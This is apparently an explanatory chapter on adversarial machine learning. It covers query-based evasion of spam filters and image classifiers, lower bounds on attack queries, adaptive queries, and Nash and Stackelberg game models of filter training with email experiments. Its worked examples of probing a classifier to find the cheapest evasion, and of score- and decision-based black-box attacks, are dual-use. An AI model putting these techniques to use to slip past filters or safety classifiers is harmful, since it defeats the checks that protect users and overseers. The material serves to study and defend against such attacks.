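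Suppose the blocked side is convex and the cost is the total size of the changes to the features. To test whether any evasion costs *C* or less, the adversary changes one feature at a time by *C*, once upwards and once downwards. With *D* features, this takes 2*D* queries. If the classifier blocks all of them, it must also block everything between them, which includes every input that costs *C* or less. If it accepts one, the adversary has an evasion that costs *C*. Either result tightens the adversary's bounds on the minimal cost, so it can bisect on *C*.

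To test a total change of 1.5 to the spam at (3, 1), the sender queries (4.5, 1), (1.5, 1), (3, 2.5) and (3, −0.5). The filter blocks all four, so no total change of 1.5 or less evades it. With a change of 2.5, the message at (3, −1.5) gets through. The smallest change that evades the filter is therefore between 1.5 and 2.5, and further rounds would narrow this range towards the true value of 2 without the sender having to work out the filter's weights.

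The number of queries is manageable even with many features. If the adversary starts with bounds on the cost that differ by a factor of 1,024, ten rounds of bisection on its logarithm bring them within 1% of each other. With 1,000 features, that takes at most 20,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version that needs fewer queries for linear classifiers than Lowd and Meek's method. They prove that no method can always succeed with fewer queries than there are features.

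The problem is harder if the accepted side is the convex one, because the smallest change that gets an input accepted may involve several features at once. Nelson and colleagues use random walks to sample the accepted region and repeatedly cut away parts that can't contain an input that needs a smaller change. The number of queries grows roughly as *D*⁵, where *D* is the number of features. This is polynomial, so it counts as efficient in theory, but for 1,000 features *D*⁵ is 10¹⁵.

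The choice of cost function matters even more. Suppose the blocked side is convex and the adversary pays the straight-line distance instead of the sum of the changes. Nelson and colleagues proved that getting within a factor of 1 + *ε* of the minimal cost can then require at least

[ (1 + *ε*)² / ((1 + *ε*)² − 1) ] ^ ((*D* − 2)/2)

queries. With 100 features, coming within 10% of the minimum can take more than 10³⁷ queries, and coming within a factor of two can take 1.3 million. The boundary may pass close to the adversary's input in some direction it hasn't tried, and the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of features. This doesn't protect a linear filter. An adversary who knows that the filter is linear can estimate its weights and calculate the cheapest move under either cost.

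All these results assume that the adversary can query any combination of feature values. A spam sender has to write an actual email that produces those values, which Nelson and colleagues describe as generally difficult. The sender may also see only some of the answers, or see them with errors.

### Attacks that see scores and attacks that see decisions

Evasion takes fewer queries if the model returns its scores. If the two-feature filter returned them, the sender could query (3, 1), (3.01, 1) and (3, 1.01) and receive 8, 8.03 and 8.04. Dividing the increases over the first score by 0.01 gives the weights, 3 and 4, so the sender needs three queries instead of about twenty.

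Attacks on image classifiers use the same principle. The adversary usually tries to reduce the margin, which is the score of the class the model currently predicts minus the highest score of any other class. Once the margin is negative, the prediction has changed. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so testing each one separately would take too many queries. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe the usual alternative. The adversary nudges the whole image in *m* random directions *u*₁, …, *u*ₘ by a small amount *μ* and computes

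the average over *i* of [ (margin at *x* + *μu*ᵢ − margin at *x*) / *μ* ] × *u*ᵢ

This average weights each direction by how much it changes the margin, so directions that lower the margin get negative weights. The average approximates the direction in which the margin increases fastest. The adversary therefore moves the image the opposite way, keeps the total change within its limit, and estimates the direction again.

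Other attacks work by trial and error, without estimating a direction. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the basic loop. The adversary generates a slightly different image, queries the model with it, and keeps it if the margin has fallen, repeating this until the margin is negative or the query budget runs out. One successful attack of this kind changes square patches of the image.

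If the model returns only its decision, a small change to the input usually leaves that decision the same, so the adversary sees no effect. *Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) reports that decision-based attacks therefore commonly start on the other side of the decision boundary. An adversary who wants a model to label a picture of a cat as a dog begins with a real picture of a dog. The model already labels this picture a dog, but it looks nothing like the cat. The adversary then changes it in small steps to look more like the cat, while making sure the model still labels it a dog.

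Bisection brings the picture to the boundary, where small random nudges are informative again because some keep the answer "dog" and others flip it. The average of the nudges that keep it points into the "dog" side, roughly perpendicular to the boundary. For example, at a point on the boundary of the two-feature filter, the nudges that get a message through are those that lower 3*a* + 4*b*. Their average lowers *a* and *b* in the ratio 3 to 4, which is the direction that lowers 3*a* + 4*b* most for a given size of change. The adversary can use this estimated direction to move along the boundary to a point nearer its original input.

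When a model has two possible decisions, each answer in a decision-based attack carries at most one bit of information. Javeri and colleagues report that score-based attacks typically need fewer queries and succeed more often. Hiding the scores is still a weak defence because, as Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out, decision-based attacks with enough queries can match or surpass attacks that have full access to the model.

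An adversary can also use its queries to train a copy of the model. It collects inputs, labels them with the model's answers, trains the copy on these labeled inputs, and attacks the copy with full knowledge of its weights. Inputs that fool the copy often fool the original too. Once it has the labels, the adversary doesn't need to query the original again.

The number of queries an adversary needs depends heavily on its goal. The 2025 phishing attack described earlier needed only about 120 queries per message against one detector, while the medians in Lowd and Meek's experiment were 9,000 or more. Lowd and Meek's algorithm has to search through at least 1,000 words to find an edit close to the smallest possible one. A sender who accepts any edit that works can stop much sooner.

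### How many queries an attack must use

If an attack takes 9,000 queries, a better one might need only 90, so Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for lower bounds on the number of queries that hold for every possible attack. Their adversary has unlimited computing power. It knows the learning algorithm, the distribution of the data and the correct label of every input, but not which examples the learner trained on. After its queries, it has to commit to how it would alter each input. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some adversary can, for 99% of training sets, cause at least half the errors that it could cause with full knowledge of the model.

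The main bound comes from counting. Each answer is yes or no, so an adversary that sends *q* queries can receive at most 2^*q* different sequences of answers and can end up with at most 2^*q* different plans. Suppose that any single plan works against at most a fraction *p* of the models that training might have produced. To cover 99% of them, the adversary needs 2^*q* × *p* to be at least 0.99, so

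*q* ≥ log₂(0.99/*p*)

If each plan works against only one model in a million, the adversary needs at least 20 queries. A learning algorithm is therefore harder to attack if its decision boundary varies a lot with the training examples, in ways the adversary can't predict.

Głuch and Urbanke compare two algorithms on a task whose two classes are parallel line segments in a plane. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its boundary in one place depends only on the examples nearby, so an adversary who queries there learns almost nothing about the boundary elsewhere. They prove that an attack on this classifier needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. If the learner fits a straight line instead, the adversary can find two points on the line with two bisections, and those points determine the whole boundary,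 however many examples the learner used.

They also studied a small neural network that has to separate two concentric spheres in *d* dimensions. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about *d*² numbers to describe, so they expect about *d*² queries to be enough for an attack. They proved a lower bound on the number of queries proportional to *d*, but only for a simplified version of the network's errors, and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack.

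High accuracy can also increase the number of queries an adversary needs. Suppose that, across possible training sets, no input within the adversary's reach has a higher probability of being misclassified than the average error rate. If that rate is one in a billion and an adversary with full knowledge could cause errors on half of all inputs, the theorem guarantees a minimum of 28 queries, which few adversaries would find a burden.

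In their later paper, Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that results of this kind show security only for some synthetic distributions. The definition also concerns an adversary who wants to fool the model on a large share of inputs, whereas a spam sender may have only one message to deliver. Even against a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on a million examples, ten queries will find where the decision boundary is crossed between that message and one that gets through.

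### Queries that depend on earlier answers

Bisection is fast because the sender chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. An adversary who can do this is called adaptive. A sender who had to write all the queries in advance would need 1,023 evenly spaced ones to locate the crossing as precisely as an adaptive sender does with ten.

Adaptivity can also break a learner's guarantees. The sharpest results concern a task slightly different from classification. A mechanism holds *n* examples drawn at random from a population, and an analyst asks it what fraction of the population has some property. These questions are called statistical queries. The mechanism must answer each one to within a small error on both the sample and the population, though it has access only to the sample.

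If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the mechanism can report the fraction in its sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, with *n* examples, the chance that a given answer is off by more than *α* is at most 2e^(−2*nα*²). With 10,000 examples and an allowed error of 5 percentage points, the mechanism could answer a billion billion questions, and the chance that any answer exceeds the allowed error would be below 0.1%.

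This guarantee fails if the analyst can use earlier answers to choose later queries. Suppose the analyst asks about many unrelated properties, each true of exactly half the population. By chance, each fraction in the sample will be slightly above or below one half, which tells the analyst whether most people in the sample have that property. The analyst then asks what fraction of people match the sample's majority on most of the properties. In the population, the answer is one half. But the people in the sample determined those majorities, so they match them more often than other people do. With as many properties as people in the sample, about 79% of the sample matches, and a mechanism that reports this figure is wrong by 29 percentage points.

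A mechanism can answer more questions accurately by adding noise to its answers, which hides the influence of any one example. Efficient mechanisms that do this can accurately answer roughly *n*² adaptive questions from *n* examples. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no efficient mechanism can answer many more than *n*³. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered this limit to about *n*² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, which matches what the noisy mechanisms achieve. With 1,000 examples, the limit is on the order of a million questions.

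Both proofs construct an analyst who works out which examples the mechanism holds. They use fingerprinting codes, which publishers can use to mark copies of a film so that a pirated version reveals who leaked it, even if several buyers have mixed their copies. Here the questions serve as the marks, and accurate answers reveal the examples the mechanism relied on. Hardt and Ullman's analyst recovers one example at a time, with about *n*² questions for each, and excludes that example from later questions. Once the analyst has recovered nearly all of them, the mechanism is in effect working from a handful of examples, and the analyst can easily find a question that the mechanism gets wrong. Steinke and Ullman use a code that recovers the examples with about *n*² questions in total.

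The same attack also severely breaches privacy, since the analyst recovers almost the entire sample. Adding enough noise to protect individual examples prevents the attack, but only up to about *n*² questions.

Both results assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. This is a standard assumption in cryptography. The analyst needs such functions for encryption, which hides how each question applies to people outside the sample. Without encryption, a mechanism could use that information to answer correctly without revealing its examples. The limit therefore applies only to mechanisms with realistic computing power, and a mechanism that can run for exponential time can answer exponentially many adaptive questions. But if each example has very many attributes, on the order of *n*², Steinke and Ullman proved that about *n*² questions defeat any mechanism,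 even one with unlimited computing power, and their proof needs no cryptographic assumption.

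## When learner and adversary choose at the same time

A customer who sends spam through an email provider's own servers has to guess how the provider's filter behaves, as described earlier, unlike a sender who has probed the filter before settling on a message. The provider, in turn, has to train its filter before it sees that spam. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, model such contests as a static game, in which each player chooses without seeing the other's choice.

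### What each side pays

The learner has *n* labelled emails and chooses the weights *w* of a linear filter. The filter multiplies each feature of an email by its weight, adds up the results to get a score *s*, and blocks the email if *s* is above zero. The adversary chooses an altered version *x′* of every training email *x*. Neither player can calculate its costs on future emails, so Brückner and colleagues calculate them on the altered training emails instead.

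Each player wants its own cost to be as low as possible. In the version of the game called Nash logistic regression, the costs are

learner's cost = [ the sum over all emails of *c* × log(1 + e^(−*ys*)) ] + (*r*/2) × |*w*|²

adversary's cost = [ the sum over all emails of *d* × log(1 + e^*s*) ] + (*t*/2) × [ the average over all emails of |*x′* − *x*|² ]

where *s* is the score of the altered email, and *y* is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

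The learner's first term is its loss, which is larger for scores on the wrong side of zero. A spam email with a score of 2 adds a loss of 0.13, and one with a score of −2 adds 2.13. The factor *c* makes some emails count more than others. For example, a provider may lose customers over a blocked business letter, while a missed spam email uses only some processing and storage. The second term is a regulariser, which penalises large weights so that the filter doesn't fit every quirk of the training set. The parameter *r* sets the strength of this penalty.

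The adversary's first term penalises high scores on any email, spam or not, because a blocked email is a loss to whoever sent it. The factor *d* in this term can differ between emails. The second term penalises changes to an email, measured as the squared distance between the original and the altered version. A large *t* makes this penalty heavy.

The learner's and the adversary's interests conflict, but they are not exactly opposite. The adversary represents everyone who sends email, including legitimate senders. On a legitimate email, the two loss functions are identical, since both players want the filter to deliver it. On spam, a change in score moves the two losses in opposite directions, but by different amounts. Lowering the score of a spam email from 2 to 0 reduces the adversary's loss by 1.43 and increases the learner's by only 0.57. The adversary also incurs a penalty for rewriting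 emails, which does not reduce the learner's loss.

### How much the adversary rewrites

If every email counts equally, the adversary's best response to a filter has a simple form:

*x′* = *x* − (*p*/*t*) × *w*, where *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *p* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the score of the altered email. The adversary therefore moves every email in the direction that lowers its score fastest. It moves high-scoring emails furthest, and moves all emails less if rewriting is difficult.

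The filter blocks a message when its score, 3*a* + 4*b* − 5, is above zero. If *t* is 1.5625, the adversary moves the spam from (3, 1) to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is zero. The sender reached the same point earlier by looking for the smallest change that gets through. A legitimate email at (0, 0) scores −5 and moves by only about 0.02, because it would be delivered anyway.

If *t* is 5, the spam moves by 0.96 and still scores 3.2, so the adversary is penalized for a change that doesn't get the message delivered, which no real sender would make. Brückner and colleagues say the adversary's loss could be 1 for a blocked email and 0 for a delivered one, which would rule out such changes. But this loss jumps at the threshold, and their proofs need losses that are smooth and convex (never curving downwards).

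At a Nash equilibrium, the filter is the best one for the altered emails, and the altered emails are the best response to that filter. According to Brückner and colleagues, it is rational to play the equilibrium only under four assumptions:

1. Both players choose at the same time.
2. Both know both cost functions and every action open to either player.
3. Both act so as to minimise their own costs.
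4. The game has exactly one equilibrium.

The first three depend on the application. The fourth depends on the cost functions, and most of the paper's mathematics concerns it.

### Why an equilibrium exists

The game has at least one equilibrium if the losses are convex, the regularisers are strongly convex, and the players' action sets are convex and compact. A strongly convex function curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. A compact set is bounded and includes its edges, so a player can't keep improving its result by choosing ever larger weights or changes.

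Under these conditions, once one player's choice is fixed, the other's cost is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Each player therefore has exactly one best response to each choice by the other, and it changes gradually as that choice changes. Brückner illustrates this with two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1, so that every pair of choices is a point in a square. One player's best responses form an unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right, and the other's form an unbroken curve from the bottom edge to the top, so the two curves must cross. Where they cross, each player's choice is the best response to the other's. Fixed-point theorems extend this argument to any number of dimensions.

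The requirement that action sets be convex fits text badly. An email either contains a word or doesn't, but a convex set that includes both possibilities must also include an email that half-contains it. Brückner and colleagues expect that allowing such emails typically makes the filter more defensive than necessary, though less defensive than a worst-case filter.

### Why there should be only one

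The curves can also cross more than once. In Brückner's illustration they cross three times, and one of these equilibria is worse for both players than another. If the players aim for different equilibria, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both.

An invented example shows how this can happen even though the two sides partly agree. Suppose newsletter publishers can mark their mail in one of two ways, and a provider can train its filter to recognise only one of the marks. The game has two equilibria, one where both sides use the first mark and one where both use the second. If the provider trains its filter to recognise the first mark and the publishers use the second, the filter blocks every newsletter. This loss has no limit, because it depends on how much the newsletters are worth.

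Nash logistic regression has exactly one equilibrium if

*r* × *t* ≥ *n* × [ the sum over all emails of *c* × *d* ]

If every email counts equally, *c* and *d* are both 1/*n*. The sum is then *n* × 1/*n*² = 1/*n*, and the condition becomes *r* × *t* ≥ 1.

The two parameters control how strongly the learner's regulariser pulls the weights towards zero and how strongly the transformation cost pulls each altered email back towards the original. If these pulls are strong enough compared with each player's influence on the other's costs, there can't be a second equilibrium. Legitimate mail determines how strong they have to be, because the proof adds the slopes of the two players' losses. These slopes partly cancel on spam, where their sum stays between −1 and 1, but they have the same sign on legitimate mail, where their sum can approach 2.

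The condition means that the learner must regularise more if the adversary faces little penalty for rewriting emails. If *t* is 8, *r* must be at least 0.125, but if *t* is 0.1, *r* must be at least 10. Brückner and colleagues find this intuitive, since training emails are a poor guide to future mail when the adversary can change a lot, and a filter that fits them closely will perform badly. Their general theorem also requires the two players' losses to have the same curvature, which they consider a crucial restriction because the equilibrium may not be unique if the cost functions differ arbitrarily.

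They also define a Nash support vector machine. The hinge loss of an ordinary support vector machine has a sharp corner, so they replace it with a similar but smooth loss. With equal weights, this version has a unique equilibrium if *r* × *t* is strictly greater than 1.

*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gave conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof. The proof concerned a matrix that describes how each player's marginal costs respond to both players' choices. It wrote this matrix as a sum of two others and showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, but that doesn't guarantee the same for the sum. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has an eigenvalue of −8. The 2012 paper, which Kanzow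 co-authored, replaces the 2009 conditions with those given above.

### Computing the equilibrium

Dalvi and colleagues' simulated filter and sender took turns replying to each other and never settled. Brückner and colleagues use two algorithms that avoid this. The first adds up how much each player could reduce its cost function by changing only its own choice, giving each email's reduction a suitable weight. This total is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. At each step, the algorithm finds both players' best responses but moves the players only part of the way towards them, choosing a distance that reduces the total. The second follows the slopes of the cost functions. It takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and uses them to make the actual move.

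To test whether the uniqueness condition matters in practice, they repeatedly drew 400 emails and ran both algorithms from random starting points. When the condition held, every run reached the same equilibrium. The runs still agreed when *r* × *t* was too small by a factor of up to 4. At factors of 8 and 16, some runs failed to converge or reached different equilibria, according to the paper's text, although the chart's legend gives these factors as 16 and 64. Either way, the condition is somewhat stricter than necessary.

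### Tests on real email

The experiments used four email collections, each sorted by date. According to Brückner, 65% to 77% of the messages in them are spam.

| Collection | Emails | Distinct terms | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007–April 2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999–May 2006 |
| The researchers' private mail | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005–March 2010 |
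| TREC 2007, a public benchmark | 75,496 | 214,839 | April–July 2007 |

Brückner and colleagues compared the two equilibrium filters with ordinary logistic regression and support vector machines, and with a worst-case filter based on Globerson and Roweis's deletion game, designed for an adversary that could delete up to 25 terms from each spam email. They scored each filter by its F-measure, the harmonic mean of the share of blocked mail that is spam and the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 1.

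In one experiment, filters learned from 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails. A simulated adversary computed its equilibrium changes from a different sample of 400 emails. The table gives the average F-measures of ordinary and Nash logistic regression over 100 repetitions.

| Collection | Unaltered mail, ordinary filter | Unaltered mail, Nash filter | Altered mail, ordinary filter | Altered mail, Nash filter |
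|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter did better on altered mail in every collection, but whether it is worth using depends on how often the adversary alters its mail. On the provider's mail, the Nash filter gained 0.013 when the adversary altered its emails and lost 0.033 when it didn't, so it would have the higher average only if the adversary altered its mail more than about 72% of the time. On the mailing lists, the threshold was 14%. The Nash support vector machine was a safer choice on the provider's mail, where it gained 0.011 and lost 0.016. All these figures favor the Nash filters somewhat, because the adversary made exactly the kind of changes that the filters were trained to handle.

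A second experiment used real spam instead of simulated changes. Brückner and colleagues trained 20 filters of each type on samples of the oldest mail, then tested them on later mail, which they divided by date into 20 batches per collection. This gave 80 comparisons between each pair of filter types. Nash logistic regression was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 of them and significantly worse in 5. The Nash support vector machine beat the ordinary one 65 times and lost twice. Each Nash filter beat the worst-case filter 57 times and lost at most 5 times. The worst-case filter lost to the ordinary support vector machine 30 times and won only 20, which supports the complaint that assuming the worst can be too pessimistic.

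Compared with the simulation, this is better evidence that the Nash filters stay accurate as spam changes. It doesn't establish that spam senders play the equilibrium, and Brückner and colleagues say they can't be certain of that. Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters, and a filter that tolerates altered emails may cope better with change of any kind. The differences were small on the TREC collection, which covers only a few months, and the researchers believe its training and test emails come from nearly the same distribution.

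The equilibrium changes look fairly plausible. In the provider's collection, the adversary in Nash logistic regression added an average of 22.5 terms to each spam email and deleted 31.2, while it added 0.7 to each legitimate email and deleted 1.0. The game allows larger changes to legitimate email, but its senders have little to gain from them. In reality, too, few legitimate senders write with a spam filter in mind, except perhaps newsletter publishers.

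Computing an equilibrium is slow. Training took up to 150 times as long as for the corresponding ordinary filter, and the accuracy advantage shrank as the number of training emails grew from 50 to 3,200. Brückner notes that providers train filters on millions of emails with hundreds of thousands of attributes, and that the adversary's side of the game has one variable for every attribute of every email. With a million emails and 500,000 attributes, there are 500 billion variables. He concludes that some of his methods cannot be applied directly at this scale.

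### Senders who don't have to guess

The assumption that both players know both cost functions is stronger than it sounds. The learner's costs depend on its training emails, so a sender who knew the learner's cost function would have to know the provider's training set. The simulation relaxed this assumption by giving the adversary its own sample from the same period.

The learner needs to know *t*, which describes how much the sender loses by rewriting emails. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by training on the oldest 2,000 emails of each collection and testing on the next 2,000. Changing *t* made almost no difference on those emails but mattered much more on later mail. They concluded that *t* is difficult to estimate without labelled examples of the altered mail or other knowledge of the sender, and fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector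 machine. Games with hidden information, discussed later, let the learner be unsure how much the adversary loses by making changes.

Simultaneous choice is the hardest assumption to defend. Because Brückner treats each spam campaign as a separate game, he explicitly excludes moves that a player makes only to learn about its opponent. Probing consists entirely of such moves, and it can take little effort, as in the attack on phishing detectors described earlier.

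If the game describes a sender's objective exactly, the sender has no reason to change its altered emails after seeing the equilibrium filter, because they are already the best response to it. Probing the filter also makes the equilibrium changes easier to find, since the sender can work them out without knowing the provider's training data.

The equilibrium filter is the learner's best choice only if the adversary's changes stay the same whatever the learner does. A sender who can probe will respond to whichever filter the learner deploys, so the learner no longer has a good reason to choose the equilibrium filter. It should instead compare filters by how they perform after the sender responds. In the earlier example with a standard and a strict filter, the learner's loss was 6 at the equilibrium but 4 when it committed to the strict filter, because the sender then had no reason to rewrite.

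Probing also helps a sender whose cost function differs from the one in the game. Suppose rewriting costs the sender far less than the learner assumed. The sender can query the filter to find changes that suit its true costs, and these may be much larger than any the learner prepared for. The equilibrium doesn't show how well the filter will then perform.

One possible remedy is to make the filter harder to learn about. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) keep the simultaneous game but let both players randomize their choices, so the sender can't know exactly which filter it faces. When senders can probe the filter, Brückner instead recommends a game in which the learner commits first. That game doesn't require a unique equilibrium, and it allows the adversary to know everything about the filter.

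## When the learner commits first and the adversary responds

Once a provider releases a filter, spam senders can study it before they write. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this as a two-stage game. The learner first chooses the filter's weights *w*. The adversary then sees them and alters its emails to minimize its own loss. The learner can work out this response in advance, so it picks the weights that minimize its own loss after the adversary has responded.

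The players have the same kinds of costs as in the simultaneous game, and a larger *t* again raises the adversary's cost of changing an email. According to Brückner, the learner still has to know both cost functions, but the adversary now only has to see the filter and know its own costs.

If the adversary has exactly one best response to each filter, committing first can't leave the learner worse off than it would be at a Nash equilibrium. The learner could always release its equilibrium filter, and the adversary would respond with its equilibrium changes.

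### A problem inside a problem

Let *X′* stand for the whole set of altered emails, and *S*(*w*) for the adversary's best responses to the weights *w*. The learner picks *w* to minimise

the largest value of [ learner's cost(*w*, *X′*) ] over all *X′* in *S*(*w*)

This resembles the formula for worst-case training, except that the adversary here chooses only among the changes that are best for itself, not among all changes within a limit.

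The learner's problem is a bilevel program, meaning an optimisation problem that contains another. To judge a candidate filter, the learner first has to solve the adversary's problem for that filter. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this setup as a special case of performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive.

The adversary's response can also change abruptly. In the two-feature example, the filter blocks a message when 3*a* + 4*b* − 5 is above zero, and a sender who values delivery at 2 moves the spam at (3, 1) a distance of 1.6 to get it through. If the learner lowers the threshold by 1 point, the sender still moves the message, now by 1.8. If the learner lowers the threshold by slightly more than 2 points, the necessary move is longer than 2, so the sender leaves the message where it was and the learner's loss on it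 drops suddenly. An algorithm that improves the weights in small steps cannot detect such a drop in advance.

Bilevel programs are NP-hard even when both players' costs and all the constraints are linear. The usual approach replaces the adversary's problem with equations that hold at its solution and solves a relaxed version of the result. Brückner and Scheffer note that such methods work only on small problems and may not reach even a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

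### One number per email

Brückner and Scheffer made the problem manageable by letting the adversary move an email to any point in feature space, whether or not anyone could write an email with those features. They also required the adversary's loss to be smooth and convex.

Consider how the adversary should change one email. Any change has a part along the weight vector *w* and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes the change longer, and therefore costlier, without affecting the score. The adversary leaves it out, so the best altered email has the form

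*x′* = *x* + *τ* × *w*

where *τ* is a single number, negative when the adversary wants a lower score. If the original score is *s*, the altered email scores *s* + *τ* × |*w*|². The adversary stops moving the email when the loss it would save by going slightly further equals the extra transformation cost. If every email counts equally, that happens when

*τ* = −(1/*t*) × [ the slope of the adversary's loss at the altered score ]

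With *n* training emails, the learner therefore needs to find *n* numbers instead of *n* altered emails. For a million emails with 500,000 attributes each, this cuts the adversary's side of the problem from 500 billion unknowns to one million.

The adversary now has only one best response in feature space, because its loss is convex and the squared distance curves upwards everywhere. Several real emails may share the same features, but the filter gives them all the same score. The learner therefore no longer has to search for the worst of several best responses, and it minimises its own objective subject to *n* equations for *τ*. This problem still isn't convex, so standard solvers may find only a local optimum.

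### What it costs to anticipate the sender

The arithmetic is simplest if the adversary's loss is the email's score. The slope is then always 1, so the adversary moves every email by −1/*t* times the weight vector. In the two-feature example, the weight vector is (3, 4), with squared length 25, so every score falls by 25/*t*.

If *t* is 5, the spam moves from (3, 1) to (2.4, 0.2). Its score falls from 8 to 3, and the filter still blocks it. If *t* is 2.5, the penalty for changes is smaller, and the spam moves farther, to (1.8, −0.6). Its score falls to −2, and the filter lets it through.

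A learner who expects this second sender can lower the threshold by 10 points, so that the filter blocks a message when 3*a* + 4*b* + 5 is above zero. The new filter catches all the spam that the old one would have caught if the sender had not altered it. But it also blocks honest mail that used to score between −10 and 0. An email at (0, 0) used to pass with a score of −5 and now scores 5.

The game doesn't count this loss if all emails have equal weight, because the adversary also represents honest senders and lowers their scores by the same 10 points. The email at (0, 0) therefore gets past the filter in the game, but few honest senders would actually rewrite their mail, so the filter would block it in practice. The learner can correct for this by giving honest mail a small weight in the adversary's cost function, so that honest mail barely moves. The learner then has to weigh the extra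 spam caught against the honest mail lost.

Within the game, the learner also has an easier option, such as halving the weights and the constant so that the filter blocks when 1.5*a* + 2*b* − 2.5 is above zero. This filter makes the same decisions on unaltered mail as the original. But the squared length of the weight vector is now 6.25, so at *t* = 2.5 the adversary lowers each score by only 2.5 points. The spam's score falls from 4 to 1.5, and the filter still blocks it.

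A learner in the simultaneous game treats the altered emails as fixed, so it has no reason to consider how its weights affect them. A learner that commits first benefits from knowing that smaller weights will lead to smaller changes, but only if the adversary cares about the score. A real spam sender usually cares only about delivery. Halving the weights doesn't move the boundary, so that sender can still get the message through with a move of 1.6.

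### Three kinds of adversary

Brückner and Scheffer studied three versions of the game, which differ in the adversary's loss. In the worst-case version, the adversary's loss is the learner's loss with the sign reversed, so the adversary tries to get spam delivered and honest mail blocked, although no honest sender wants their mail blocked. The two losses can't both be convex unless they are linear, so the reduction to one number per email doesn't apply. The problem splits into a separate worst-case search for each email, as in the worst-case training described earlier. If the learner uses the hinge loss, the result is a variant of the existing support vector machine for invariances. Brückner points out that this version is a zero-sum game only if both players' penalty terms are zero.

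With a hinge-loss learner, the linear version in the example above is equivalent to another existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins. An ordinary support vector machine is trained to give every spam email a score of at least 1 and every other email a score of at most −1. With uneven margins, the targets for the unaltered training emails become at least 1 + *κ* for spam and at most −1 + *κ* for other mail, where *κ* = |*w*|²/*t* is the number of points by which the adversary lowers each score. As *t* grows, *κ* shrinks towards zero and the method approaches the ordinary one.

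Brückner and Scheffer find the uneven margins intuitive because spam varies a lot and honest mail hardly changes, but the formula protects honest mail less than that suggests. If *κ* is 10, an honest training email can score as high as 9 without adding to the learner's loss, and the finished filter will block that email unless its sender makes the expected change.

In the logistic version, the adversary's loss, log(1 + e^*s*), and its best response to a given filter are the same as in Nash logistic regression. At *t* = 2.5, the spam's score falls from 8 to about 0.9, so the filter still blocks it, while the score of the honest email at (0, 0) falls only from −5 to about −5.06. This version satisfies the conditions for the reduction to one number per email, and Brückner and Scheffer don't equate it with any earlier method.

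On real email, the logistic adversary with *t* = 4 added an average of 14.6 words to each spam email and deleted 17.6, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for non-spam email. With *t* = 64, it added 7.1 words to spam and deleted 8.7, and left non-spam email essentially unchanged. The logistic loss thus leaves non-spam email nearly unchanged without any special weights.

### Results on historical email

Brückner and Scheffer tested these filters in the same way as the Nash filters, on the same four email collections. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 other messages drawn from a collection's 4,000 oldest emails, with 20 repetitions, and then tested it on the later mail in 20 batches, in date order. For each version of the game, the table counts the statistically significant wins and losses in F-measure across 80 comparisons with each other method.

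| Compared with | Logistic version | Linear version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 won, 6 lost | 54 won, 6 lost | 50 won, 8 lost |
| Logistic regression | 57 won, 5 lost | 48 won, 6 lost | 29 won, 0 lost |
| Support vector machine for invariances | 30 won, 18 lost | 23 won, 20 lost | 10 won, 39 lost |
| Nash logistic regression | 16 won, 14 lost | 17 won, 33 lost | 2 won, 57 lost |

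The logistic version clearly beat the filters that ignore the adversary but performed nearly the same as the Nash filter. The difference between those two wasn't significant in 50 of those 80 comparisons. The 80 results also aren't fully independent, because each collection's 20 batches tested the same 20 trained filters.

The Nash filter in this comparison was the 2009 version, whose uniqueness proof contained the flaw that Kanzow later found. Brückner reran the experiment for his thesis. He did not directly compare the two kinds of game, but the results against the ordinary support vector machine are similar. The logistic Stackelberg filter won 63 comparisons and lost 5, about the same as the Nash support vector machine, while Nash logistic regression won 57 and lost 8.

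The rerun also changes what can be concluded about worst-case training. In 2011 the support vector machine for invariances was trained to withstand an adversary who rescales features, and it beat the ordinary support vector machine by 64 to 2. The version that did poorly in the thesis was trained to withstand an adversary who deletes features. Its results are therefore evidence against training for worst-case deletions, not against worst-case training in general.

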